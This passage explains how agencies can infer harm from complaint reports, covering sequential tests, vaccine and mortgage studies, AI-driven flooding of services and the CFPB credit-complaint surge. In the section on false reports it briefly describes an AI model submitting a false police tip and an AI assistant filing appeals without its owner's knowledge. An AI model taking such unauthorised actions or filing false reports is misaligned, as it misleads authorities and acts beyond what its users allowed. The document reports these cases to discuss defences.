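If the group's over-representation is 1.75 and it over-reports by at most 25 per cent (b = 1.25), its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40 per cent more often than average.

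The benefits agency can apply this to its 500 claimants with two part-time jobs, who receive 0.5 per cent of its 100,000 decisions. The software gets 50 of their decisions wrong. If 20 per cent of people with wrong decisions and 1 per cent of everyone else send reports, the group sends about 14.5 of the agency's 1,380 reports, or 1.05 per cent. The group's share of reports is 2.1 times its share of decisions, but its true relative risk is 5, because its error rate is 10 per cent and the agency's is 2 per cent.

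The difference arises because nearly everyone files mistaken reports at the same rate, which dilutes the group's share of reports. The group's report-to-incidence ratio is 14.5 / 50 = 0.29, compared with 1,380 / 2,000 = 0.69 for the whole agency, even though the group's members are just as willing to report as other claimants. An analyst who assumed b = 1 would reach the correct but conservative conclusion that the relative risk was at least 2.1.

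If the agency has estimated its reporting rates from re-checks, it can calculate the group's error rate directly. Dai and colleagues express the group's true and false reporting rates as multiples of the share of the whole population that reports, which here is 1.38 per cent. The true reporting rate of 20 per cent is 14.49 times that share, and the false reporting rate of 1 per cent is 0.72 times it. The error rate is then

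(over-representation − false multiple) / (true multiple − false multiple) = (2.10 − 0.72) / (14.49 − 0.72) ≈ 10%

This recovers the right answer, but only because the invented agency knows both rates exactly.

### Testing after every new report

An agency will want to check the figures whenever a report comes in. An ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm has that chance each time someone runs it, so an analyst who runs it after every report will probably see a false alarm eventually. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the analyst checks.

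Dai and colleagues adapted two kinds. Both ask whether a group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of the reference population. Their sequential Z-test counts the group's reports and raises an alarm when the count reaches

tβμ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(K × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here t is the number of reports so far, μ is the group's share of the reference population, K is the number of groups under test and α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. The first term is the highest average count the group could have without exceeding the limit, and the second allows for chance and repeated checks. Setting C to ½ gives a guarantee that holds for any number of reports. A smaller value, √(βμ(1 − βμ)), raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports, so the researchers required a minimum number of reports before that version could raise an alarm.

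For a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, with β = 2 and α = 10 per cent, the test checks whether the group sends more than 20 per cent of reports. With C = ½ and 29 groups tested, it requires 43 of the first 100 reports to come from the group, or 275 of the first 1,000. The required share falls from 43 to 27.5 per cent because chance matters less as reports accumulate.

The betting-style test works like a series of bets on where the next report will come from. The gambler starts with €1. In the same example, a simple version of the bet multiplies the money by 1.8 if the next report comes from the group and by 0.8 if it does not. If the group sends exactly 20 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning €1 into €10 in such a game is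 at most 10 per cent. The agency can therefore raise an alarm when the money reaches €10 and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 10 per cent.

If the group really sends 40 per cent of reports, the money typically grows by about 11 per cent per report and reaches €10 after about 23 reports. Dai and colleagues' version also adjusts the size of the bet after each report, based on the reports so far.

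Testing many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. With 29 independent tests, each allowed a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 95 per cent. The researchers use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance by the number of groups. In the betting example, the alarm for each of the 29 groups would sound at €290 instead of €10, after about 56 reports instead of 23. With 115 groups, it would sound at €1,150, after about 70. Quadrupling the number of groups adds only 14 reports because the money grows by a percentage with each report.

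Drug researchers often use a looser correction. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in Japan's reporting database, keeps the thresholds that Evans and colleagues used and adds the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of having any false alarms. It suits an office that can investigate a few false leads, although the standard version is not designed for checking after every report.

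### Results on vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on past VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, taking the reports in the order they arrived. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10 per cent chance of any false alarm. They set β at 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the whole population's reporting rate.

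| Test | Alarm for men aged 18 to 29 | Alarm for boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Z-test with the approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting-style test | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Z-test with the exact guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The numbers count all the myocarditis reports received by that date, including those about other groups. The alarm for boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting-style test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in about 80 of those orders, and the exact Z-test did so in about 20.

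These results are encouraging because later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In early 2021, anyone running the test would have had to learn that from another source, such as doctors' published descriptions of individual cases. The test also can't show whether the vaccine caused the myocarditis. If young men are more prone to the disease anyway, they would be over-represented even among people who had received a placebo. A benefits agency can avoid this problem by defining the harm as a wrong decision, which it can check in the files.

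The second experiment used US mortgage applications from 2019. The news outlet The Markup had found racial disparities in that year's approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants from three large lenders and defined harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age.

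Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who reports a refusal. In the first, people in better financial health report more. Ninety per cent of refused applicants with healthy debt levels report, compared with 50 per cent of those with manageable debts, 30 per cent of those with unmanageable debts and 10 per cent of those who are struggling. In the second, everyone who is refused reports. In the third, people in worse financial health report more, and the figures for the same four groups are 10, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The table gives the betting-style test's average results over 100 random orders.

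| Who reports more | Largest over-reporting by any group (b) | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy people | 1.4 | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 2.3 | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Struggling people | 2.7 | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

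The least reliable reports produced the fastest alarms, so a quick alarm is not a sign of severe harm. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait for an alarm 11 to 26 times as long, and in one of the 100 runs under the first assumption, the test had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β, since an operator may validly rerun the test with a higher one.

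The flagged groups did suffer more harm, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. With β = 1.2 and b = 2.7, it guarantees only a relative risk of at least 1.2 / 2.7 = 0.44, which even a group with less than half the average harm could meet. The tests did better than this, apparently because lenders who often refused a group also often refused its healthier applicants. That might not hold in another system. Even here, when struggling people reported more, the approximate Z-test with β = 1.6 flagged groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05.

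A relative risk of 1.7 doesn't prove discrimination either. Lenders consider more than debt and income, so someone would still have to examine the refusals to find out why they happened.

### When a group reports more without suffering more

The method depends on b, which the agency cannot estimate from reports alone. If the group with over-representation of 1.75 could be over-reporting by a factor of 2, the guaranteed relative risk falls to 0.875, so its members may suffer less harm than average. Factors of that size are realistic, since residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable tree problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. The agency can estimate b by re-checking unchallenged decisions within each group. It should do so before it sees the test results, because an analyst who wants an alarm could otherwise choose a value of b low enough to produce one.

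Under-reporting hides harm in the same way. If the people with two part-time jobs were half as likely as others to report anything, they would send about seven reports instead of 14.5. Their over-representation would fall to about 1.1, and no test would flag them, although a tenth of the decisions about them would still be wrong.

Publicity can suddenly change reporting rates. Suppose 5,000 of the agency's claimants are students, with the same 2 per cent error rate as everyone else. They normally send 69 of the 1,380 reports, which matches their 5 per cent share of claimants. Then a television programme covers student debts, and students become three times as likely to report, whether the decisions on their claims were right or wrong. They now send 207 of 1,518 reports, or 13.6 per cent, and are over-represented by a factor of 2.7. A test with β = 2 would eventually flag them, though the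 software makes no more errors on their claims than before.

The European Medicines Agency lists several harmless reasons for a surge in reports, including publicity, rising use of a product, duplicate reports and schemes that encourage patients to report. It notes that tracking a drug's ratios over time is less vulnerable to general publicity than counting its reports, because news about a drug tends to bring in reports of every kind. Tracking ratios helps less when the news is about one symptom or one group of claimants.

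The agency shouldn't discard reports that follow a television programme, since many may come from people who hadn't realised they could complain. In the example, the students' true reports rise from 20 to 60, and the agency can correct 40 more wrong decisions. But it can't treat the increase as evidence that the software got worse. To check whether it did, the agency can compare the results of random re-checks from before and after the broadcast.

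Reporters also influence one another directly. In the simple betting example with 29 groups, ten reports in a row from the same group turn €1 into €357, enough to raise an alarm. Those reports would be strong evidence if ten people had written independently, but closer to a single report if one claimant had persuaded nine friends from the same group to write. Dai and colleagues assume that each report is an independent draw. They note that other models could replace this one, but the analyst would still need to know who had influenced whom. The form could ask how the reporter heard about the channel. The agency could count a cluster of friends once in the test while still investigating each person's case, though organised campaigns need stronger defences.

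### Requiring several accusers

When a harm is one that a person chooses to commit, requiring a second accusation before acting can change what people do and make each accusation weaker evidence. An agency might still hesitate to act against a caseworker on one claimant's word and decide to wait for another, because two accusations seem obviously better evidence than one.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) compares two ways of judging someone who faces several accusations. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a caseworker threatened claimant A and, independently, the same chance that he or she threatened claimant B. If the agency requires 90 per cent certainty about a specific offence, it can't act. If it requires 90 per cent certainty only that the caseworker threatened at least one of them, it can act, because that probability is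 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent. Some legal scholars favour adding up the evidence this way.

The calculation treats the two threats as independent, but Pei and Strulovici argue that a caseworker who knows the rule will not make them independently. In their model, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, each with a different witness. A witness wants to see offences punished but fears retaliation, especially if the accusation fails, and may also have a private reason to help or hurt the accused. The punishment is severe, and the judge convicts if it is probable enough that the accused committed at least one offence.

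1. The judge ends up convicting only when both witnesses accuse. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and the severe punishment would deter every offence. But then the judge would have no reason to believe any accusation, which contradicts the starting point.
2. Since a single accusation goes unpunished, the offender commits one offence at most.
3. A witness who sees an offence therefore infers that the other witness probably saw none. Expecting to be alone, and exposed to retaliation, the witness is less willing to speak.
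4. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other one did see something. Anyone with a grudge now has a better chance of finding support for a false accusation.

True accusations become less likely and false ones more likely, so each accusation is weaker evidence for the judge. As a result, offenders commit offences more often. In the model, adding witnesses makes each witness more likely to accuse, but it makes their reports less informative, even when the judge pools them all.

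Judging each accusation separately avoids this. One offence no longer affects the risk of punishment for another, so a witness has no reason to guess what others saw. As the punishment grows, accusations become more reliable and offences rarer. If separate judgments are impractical, a milder punishment can help, because the judge can then sometimes act on a single accusation. Fewer people then offend, but those who do may offend more than once.

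This is a theoretical result, and nobody has tested it on real accusations. It assumes that offenders know the rule and plan around it, which many people who bully claimants probably don't do. It also assumes that the punishment is large compared with the offender's gain. In a later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2021) note that adding up the evidence has the advantage of lowering the maximum number of offences, even though it makes offences more frequent on average.

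The argument doesn't apply to software faults. A program that miscounts part-time wages doesn't stop at one victim to avoid a second complaint, so five independent letters about it do strengthen one another. When caseworkers are accused, the agency would do better to judge each accusation on its own evidence and respond to a single one with something mild, such as a review of the caseworker's recent files. The survey of Bangladeshi garment workers gives a practical reason for this too, since few teams with one complainant had a second.

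## Handling false, duplicated and mass-produced reports

A count of reports is useful only if the agency knows roughly how many people submitted them and whether those people mean what they wrote. Writing a complaint used to take enough effort that few people would write one they didn't believe, but the effort also kept many honest people from complaining. AI tools have removed much of that effort, so an agency may receive more true reports and more bad ones.

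### Sorting reports by kind

A benefits agency should sort flawed reports by what is wrong with them. If its clerks mark every unwelcome letter as spam, they will treat a claimant who used a chatbot to write one like a forger.

| Kind of report | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A claimant thinks holiday pay doesn't count as wages | Explain the rule, and rewrite the decision letter if many people misread it |
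| Duplicate | A claimant sends one complaint online, by post and by telephone | Merge the copies and keep any new facts |
| True report written with AI | A chatbot turns one wrong payslip into ten pages of legal argument | Ask which fact is wrong, then check it as usual |
| Paid template | A firm sends 2,000 nearly identical letters for a fee | Ask each claimant to confirm the letter and add the facts of their own case |
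| Forged evidence | A claimant alters the total on a payslip | Ask the employer or the tax office |
| Malicious report | Someone with a grudge invents a threat by a caseworker | Investigate before taking any serious action against the caseworker |
| Report filed by a software agent | An AI assistant appeals against every payment without its owner's knowledge | Ask the owner whether the appeal should go ahead |

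Templated and duplicate reports can contain true complaints. If a welfare organisation sends the same letter for 50 clients who each have two part-time jobs, the letters are not independent evidence of a fault, but a filter that removed the copies would discard 49 people's claims.

It is now easy to forge evidence for everyday complaints. A customer of a food delivery service can photograph a properly cooked burger, have an AI tool turn the middle pink, and ask for a refund. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports that some people in Brazil have tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Whoever receives the picture or certificate has to check other evidence, such as whether other customers complained about the same kitchen that evening or whether the clinic has a record of the patient.

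Some false reports come from AI models. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

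The threat of prosecution would not have prevented this false tip, because no person had decided to lie. Quick notice from Anthropic would have helped more. An agency can ask software agents to identify themselves and name a responsible person, and can give developers an address for withdrawing reports. A malfunctioning agent may ignore a request to identify itself, so the agency should also contact the claimant before it changes anything.

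### Evidence of flooding

Schmitz and colleagues use "flooding" to mean that AI agents have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests, straining a public service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. To look for cases, they had a language model suggest services in 12 countries that might be affected. It suggested 2,288, and they kept those that met three conditions.

1. AI could make the service easier to use in some specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
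2. Official statements or another good source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. The affected body, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials named AI as a cause in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 cases in both groups. In 87 per cent of cases, people used AI to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely attributed the rise to AI. They received some letters more than 4,000 pages long.

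The researchers acknowledge that their study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Under the third condition, the data include a service only if somebody has already blamed AI. The study therefore has no unaffected services for comparison and can't estimate what share of services have the problem. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the plotted increases began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

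Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials and outside sources in many places to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair point, but officials read the same news, and an understaffed office has a reason to blame AI for its backlog. The third condition probably excludes some real cases too, because an official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

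Reports can also surge without abuse. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, long before chatbots could write complaints, reports rose by 33 per cent. In most of the 84 cases, the people making requests appear to have acted in good faith. The damage so far is moderate, mainly overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets.

### Five million complaints about credit reports

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has much better figures on its own surge in complaints, but people disagree bitterly about what they mean. Most of the complaints concern three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which keep files on Americans' debts and sell reports to lenders and others. A mistake in a file can keep someone from getting a loan, a home or a job. People can dispute a mistake with the company directly or send a complaint through the CFPB.

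The CFPB received about 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025, according to a statement it issued in June 2026. The number of people complaining is smaller, because one online submission can name up to four companies and counts as a complaint about each. Someone who finds the same false debt in all three of their credit files and also blames the lender adds four complaints to the total.

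The CFPB gives several overlapping reasons for the increase. Credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries on their credit files, use the complaint system as a business tool. Influencers urge their followers to complain. AI tools can act on a person's behalf, and new businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate entries. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), published in March, also says that AI agents help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

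Complaints of all kinds nearly tripled from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have started the rise. But AI may well have accelerated it, because complaints roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 6.6 million.

The annual report's main measure of abuse is the 469,800 complaints that companies returned on suspicion of fraud, about 8 per cent of those forwarded to them. One credit bureau made more than 90 per cent of these returns. Fraudsters have little reason to target only one of three similar companies, so the figure probably reflects how readily that bureau suspects fraud more than how common fraud is.

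The credit bureaus told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit repair firms file a large number of them. Experian had argued in a public letter that this was true of the vast majority of recent complaints, and that it should not have to respond to each one. Joann Needleman, a financial services lawyer quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, said that real disputes were being lost among the false ones. If she is right, people with genuine errors in their files have as much reason as the companies to want the false complaints stopped.

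But the credit bureaus' filters have also blocked genuine complaints. Third parties may complain for someone else if they have permission and disclose their role. ProPublica reported that the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee both found that the bureaus' methods for spotting undisclosed third parties were too broad and led the bureaus to dismiss legitimate concerns. The credit file of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. After several failed attempts to correct it, she sent a dispute by certified mail with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the dispute came from her.

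### Complaints closed with relief

The share of complaints that led to a correction may not be a reliable estimate of the share that was valid. In 2025 the three credit bureaus were the subject of about 5.1 million complaints and closed 2.1 million, or 41 per cent, with "non-monetary relief", which usually means a change to the person's file.

The true share could be lower. National Mortgage News describes how credit repair firms challenge every negative entry to clog investigations and get accurate entries removed. If a company deletes an accurate entry to avoid investigating, it can still record the complaint as closed with relief. The CFPB also found that companies had been using different definitions of the term.

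The share could also be higher, because a company may refuse valid complaints. ProPublica found that Experian granted relief in nearly 20 per cent of complaints in 2024 but less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. Even if all 5.1 million complaints had been about Experian, it would have granted relief in fewer than 51,000, so at least 97 per cent of the 2.1 million closures came from the other two companies. Experian's files probably did not have so few errors when the other two companies were correcting so many.

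ProPublica links the falls to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which dropped enforcement actions and froze investigations from early 2025. Equifax, the exception, had signed a binding agreement with the CFPB to improve how it investigates disputes, days before the administration took office. TransUnion said it had changed how it processes complaints from third parties. Under either explanation, the relief rate depends both on how companies choose to handle complaints and on how many complaints are right.

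The CFPB could get a much better estimate of the share of complaints that are valid by investigating a random sample. In August 2026 it said that its complaint process does not verify the allegations in each complaint, and practically cannot. But 1,000 randomly chosen complaints would be enough to estimate the valid share to within about three percentage points, provided investigators could resolve nearly all of them using evidence from lenders as well as the credit bureaus.

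### The CFPB's new barriers

The CFPB made complaints harder to submit. From 4 February 2026, notices told people that they must first dispute an error with the credit bureau, and must not complain to the CFPB while that dispute is pending or within 45 days of filing it. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* that people must also attest that they have disputed the error and that their complaint is truthful. If they haven't waited, the CFPB may not process the complaint.

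The next changes came on 24 June, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026). People who create an online account now have to verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, a form of two-factor login. The CFPB also gave third parties clearer instructions to disclose their role, planned to check postal addresses, and issued a manual so that companies would use the same definitions of relief. It is considering a new category that companies could use to return complaints from people who appear to be abusing the system.

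Consumer groups objected to nearly all of this. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), Chi Chi Wu, who directs the centre's work on credit reporting, argued that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require anyone to go to the credit bureaus first. The groups also said that the notices appear before people file complaints of any kind, including those about mortgages, and will intimidate them. Cooley thought the notices applied only to complaints about credit reports.

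The prior-dispute rule is also hard to enforce fairly because the records conflict. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 per cent of people complaining about inaccurate files or poor investigations said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37 per cent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 per cent, while Experian confirmed it about as often as consumers claimed it. If the CFPB relied on the companies' records, whether someone could complain would depend heavily on the company. Like consumers and their helpers, the credit bureaus also use templates. The same report found that they had sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times.

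The phone requirement shuts out people without a mobile phone. The National Consumer Law Center added in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the CFPB had neither explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate complaint nor given evidence that abuse was widespread. Dean Kaplan, who runs a commercial debt collection agency and has no obvious interest in encouraging complaints, told National Mortgage News that extra login steps would deter legitimate complaints without meaningfully reducing frivolous ones.

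In August the CFPB also stopped publishing the text of complaints, saying the accounts are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative. All three points are true, so the text should be used with care, but it can still be valuable. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using the complaints to spot larger trends while working as a data reporter at ProPublica. Outsiders also need the text to test the CFPB's claims about mass-produced complaints, because the same wording in thousands of complaints is the clearest sign of a template. The texts already published remain available in the CFPB's online reading room.

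Complaints did not fall after the February notices. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, a foreclosure marketer's page based on the CFPB's public database, lists 541,194 complaints for January 2026, 496,920 for February and 662,917 for May. February's total was lower only because the month is shorter, and the total for January to May was 45 per cent higher than a year earlier. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026) separately counts a much smaller set of complaints and shows a rise of 34.8 per cent. The notices may still have deterred some people, because complaints might have risen even more without them.

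The notices may have deterred the wrong people. *Vehicle Loan Complaints to CFPB Drop in Second Quarter* (Clark, 2026) reported that complaints about lending fell from April to June in every category except mortgages. This is roughly what one would expect if the notices put off ordinary borrowers while credit repair firms clicked through them, though loan complaints could have fallen for many other reasons. There is less evidence about the June changes. In November, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that complaints were up and fewer consumers were getting relief, so the phone requirement does not seem to have ended the surge.

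### What a flood does to the agency's numbers

If complaining to the benefits agency becomes easier, the effect on the reliability of reports depends on who complains more. At the original rates, 20 per cent of people with wrong decisions and 1 per cent of people with right ones report an error, and a report has a 29 per cent chance of being correct. If AI tools raised the false reporting rate to 4 per cent and changed nothing else, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 20% ÷ 4% = 5, the odds that a report is correct would become 5 to 49, and its chance of being correct would fall to 9 per cent.

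But the tools may also help people who were too ill, busy or discouraged to write. If the true reporting rate rises to 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 4% = 15 and the chance of an error is 23 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many errors the agency would find if its investigators could still check only 1,380 reports a year and chose them at random.

| | True reports | Mistaken reports | Chance that a report is right | Errors found in 1,380 checks |
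|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 400 | 980 | 29% | 400 |
| More mistaken reports | 400 | 3,920 | 9% | 128 |
| More mistaken and more true reports | 1,200 | 3,920 | 23% | 323 |

The larger flood contains 800 more true reports than the smaller one, each about a decision that the agency would otherwise probably have left uncorrected. An official who counts only letters would see 5,120 instead of 4,320, and might respond to both floods in the same way. Even with the extra true reports, the same number of investigators would find 323 errors, down from 400 before the flood. To benefit from the extra information, the agency has to check more reports or choose better which ones to check.

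A barrier raises the share of reports that are true only if it deters a larger share of mistaken reports than of true ones. Suppose that, in the larger flood, an identity check deters three-quarters of the mistaken reports and half of the true ones. This leaves 980 mistaken reports and 600 true ones, so 38 per cent of the remaining reports are true, and the agency finds 524 errors in 1,380 checks. It corrects more decisions than it would without the barrier, but 600 people who received wrong decisions have been deterred from reporting them.

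Now suppose the mistaken reports come mostly from firms whose software fills in the extra fields, while many of the true ones come from people without a mobile phone. If the barrier deters a quarter of the mistaken reports and half of the true ones, 2,940 mistaken reports and 600 true ones remain. A report's chance of being right falls to 17 per cent, and the same number of checks finds only 234 errors. The total number of reports falls in both cases, so the agency can't judge the barrier by that alone. It should investigate a random sample of reports from before and after the change, and re-check some unchallenged decisions to find out who stopped reporting.

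### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Invented people, and one person posing as many | Mistaken or template reports from real people | People without a phone or identity documents, and those afraid to give a name |
| Fees | Bulk reports with little chance of success | Firms that expect to earn more than the fee | Poor people, including those whose benefit the agency has wrongly cut |
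| Rate limits | Bulk reports from one account, phone or address | Very long reports, and senders with many accounts | Families who share a phone, library users and organisations with many clients |
| Length limits | Letters of 4,000 pages | Large numbers of short reports | People with complicated cases |
| Merging duplicates | Repeated work on one complaint | Copies that AI has reworded | People whose different problems the software wrongly merges |
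| Penalties | Some deliberate lies | Software agents and senders whom nobody can trace | Honest people who are unsure of their facts |

Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to flooding by making submission harder in 14 of the 84 cases. Such measures are popular because they are quick. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a public consultation. The researchers warn that these measures mostly deter people who are poor or struggle with technology, and that in many places it is illegal to charge for a welfare application. Some barriers also become less effective as AI improves. For example, the picture puzzles on websites no longer detect bots reliably.

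Removing the profit from mass submissions can reduce them without preventing anyone from submitting. After a surge in objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, a reform stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain types of request, but owners could still object. A benefits agency that receives submissions based on paid templates could ask for a similar rule, though some claimants might then lose paid help they need.

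The benefits agency already prints a reference code on its decision letters, which can serve as an inexpensive identity check. Only someone with access to the letter is likely to know the code, and the agency can use it to merge all complaints about one decision into a single case. If a firm or a software agent sent 1,000 letters about one decision, they would still create only one case. Claimants would not need a phone or have to pay a fee. The agency could also ask for a summary of up to 300 words and accept attachments of any length, so that a clerk can find the disputed fact and claimants with complicated cases can still explain them in full. Anonymous warnings about faults have no code and would need a separate queue with its own random checks. Codes won't stop a firm from writing on behalf of 2,000 real claimants, but the agency may have made an error in each of those cases.

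### Trusted flaggers and repeated unfounded notices

The EU's Digital Services Act treats some senders of notices about illegal content differently based on who they are or how they have used the system. A national regulator can give "trusted flagger" status to organisations that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms and work accurately and objectively. Platforms must give their notices priority, but the platforms still decide whether the content is illegal. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year, and the regulator can withdraw the status if they no longer meet the conditions.

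A benefits agency could give similar priority to welfare organisations that check their clients' complaints before sending them. It could then reach some well-prepared reports quickly when it receives a flood of reports. But claimants without an organisation behind them would wait longer each time a prioritised report was handled before theirs, so the agency should reserve some of its investigators for reports from individuals.

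If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, the Act also requires the platform to warn them first and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded submissions, their share of the person's total, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. A welfare organisation with 20 unfounded complaints among 1,000 should therefore be treated more leniently than someone whose 20 complaints were all unfounded.

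"Manifestly unfounded" is a much stricter test than "not substantiated". A claimant who loses three disputes because an employer destroyed the payslips has not misused the reporting channel. Even when someone has misused it, the agency should suspend only that person's general warnings about the system and keep accepting requests to correct their own benefit. It can put those requests in a slower queue unless they mention something urgent. A person who has complained without reason five times may still face eviction because a sixth decision is wrong.

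## Weighting reporters by track record and by agreement

An agency with more reports than its investigators can handle has to decide which to check first. It could favour reporters who have been right before, or claims accepted by people who usually disagree with each other. It could also reward answers in a way that gives reporters a reason to be honest. All three approaches produce a score without anyone having to investigate every case, but a coordinated group can distort any of them.

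### Learning from past findings

The obvious measure of a reporter's reliability is the share of their past reports that investigators substantiated. It misleads when the record is short, because someone with one substantiated report out of one would seem infallible. A common remedy is to start everyone with a few imaginary reports. Statisticians call the version with two correct and two incorrect reports a Beta(2,2) prior. The score is then

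reliability = (2 + substantiated reports) / (4 + investigated reports)

A welfare organisation with 8 substantiated reports out of 10 scores 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Someone with one out of one scores 60 per cent, and a newcomer scores 50. Even after ten reports, the organisation's true reliability could still easily be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent.

The benefits agency knows that about 29 per cent of its reports are right, so 50 per cent is too high a score for a newcomer. Starting every reporter with two correct and five incorrect reports gives newcomers 2/7, or 29 per cent, and the organisation 10/17, or 59 per cent. The choice of prior matters less as the record grows. With 80 substantiated reports out of 100, the organisation would score 79 per cent under the first prior and 77 per cent under the second.

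A biased investigator can make an honest reporter look unreliable. Suppose 80 of the organisation's 100 reports are right, but an investigator who insists on payslips substantiates 40. The organisation's score is then 42/104, or about 40 per cent. A longer record would make the agency more confident in the wrong figure. The agency can limit the damage by leaving unresolved reports out of both counts and having a second investigator reinvestigate a sample.

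Most harmed people report too rarely to build up a track record. Suppose each claimant gets one decision a year, errors fall at random and 1.38 per cent of claimants send a report each year. Only about 6 per cent of those who report in a ten-year period would report more than once in it. The real share would be higher, because a faulty rule can hit the same person every year. Even so, track records mainly suit organisations, lawyers and caseworkers, who report often.

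A dishonest firm can build a good record with easy cases and then use it to get false reports prioritised. Forty substantiated reports about misspelt names would give it a score of 42/44, or 95 per cent, and its invented wage disputes would go to the front of the queue. Scoring each type of report separately makes this harder, as does checking some reports at random, whatever their score. Without identity checks, a firm with a bad record can start again under a new name.

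### Estimating reliability when nobody knows the truth

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate patients' true answers from imperfect records of those answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The Dawid–Skene method needs several people to judge the same cases. *DAiSEE* (2016) describes the steps and uses the method to label video clips of people as bored, engaged, confused or frustrated.

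1. Estimate the correct answer in each case from everyone's judgments, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each person's error rates as if those answers were true.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates settle.

Suppose three clerks review the same reports. Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Cleo 60 per cent. In one case Ana thinks the decision was wrong, while Ben and Cleo think it was right. If their errors are independent, the probability of these answers is

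- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the decision was wrong
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it was right

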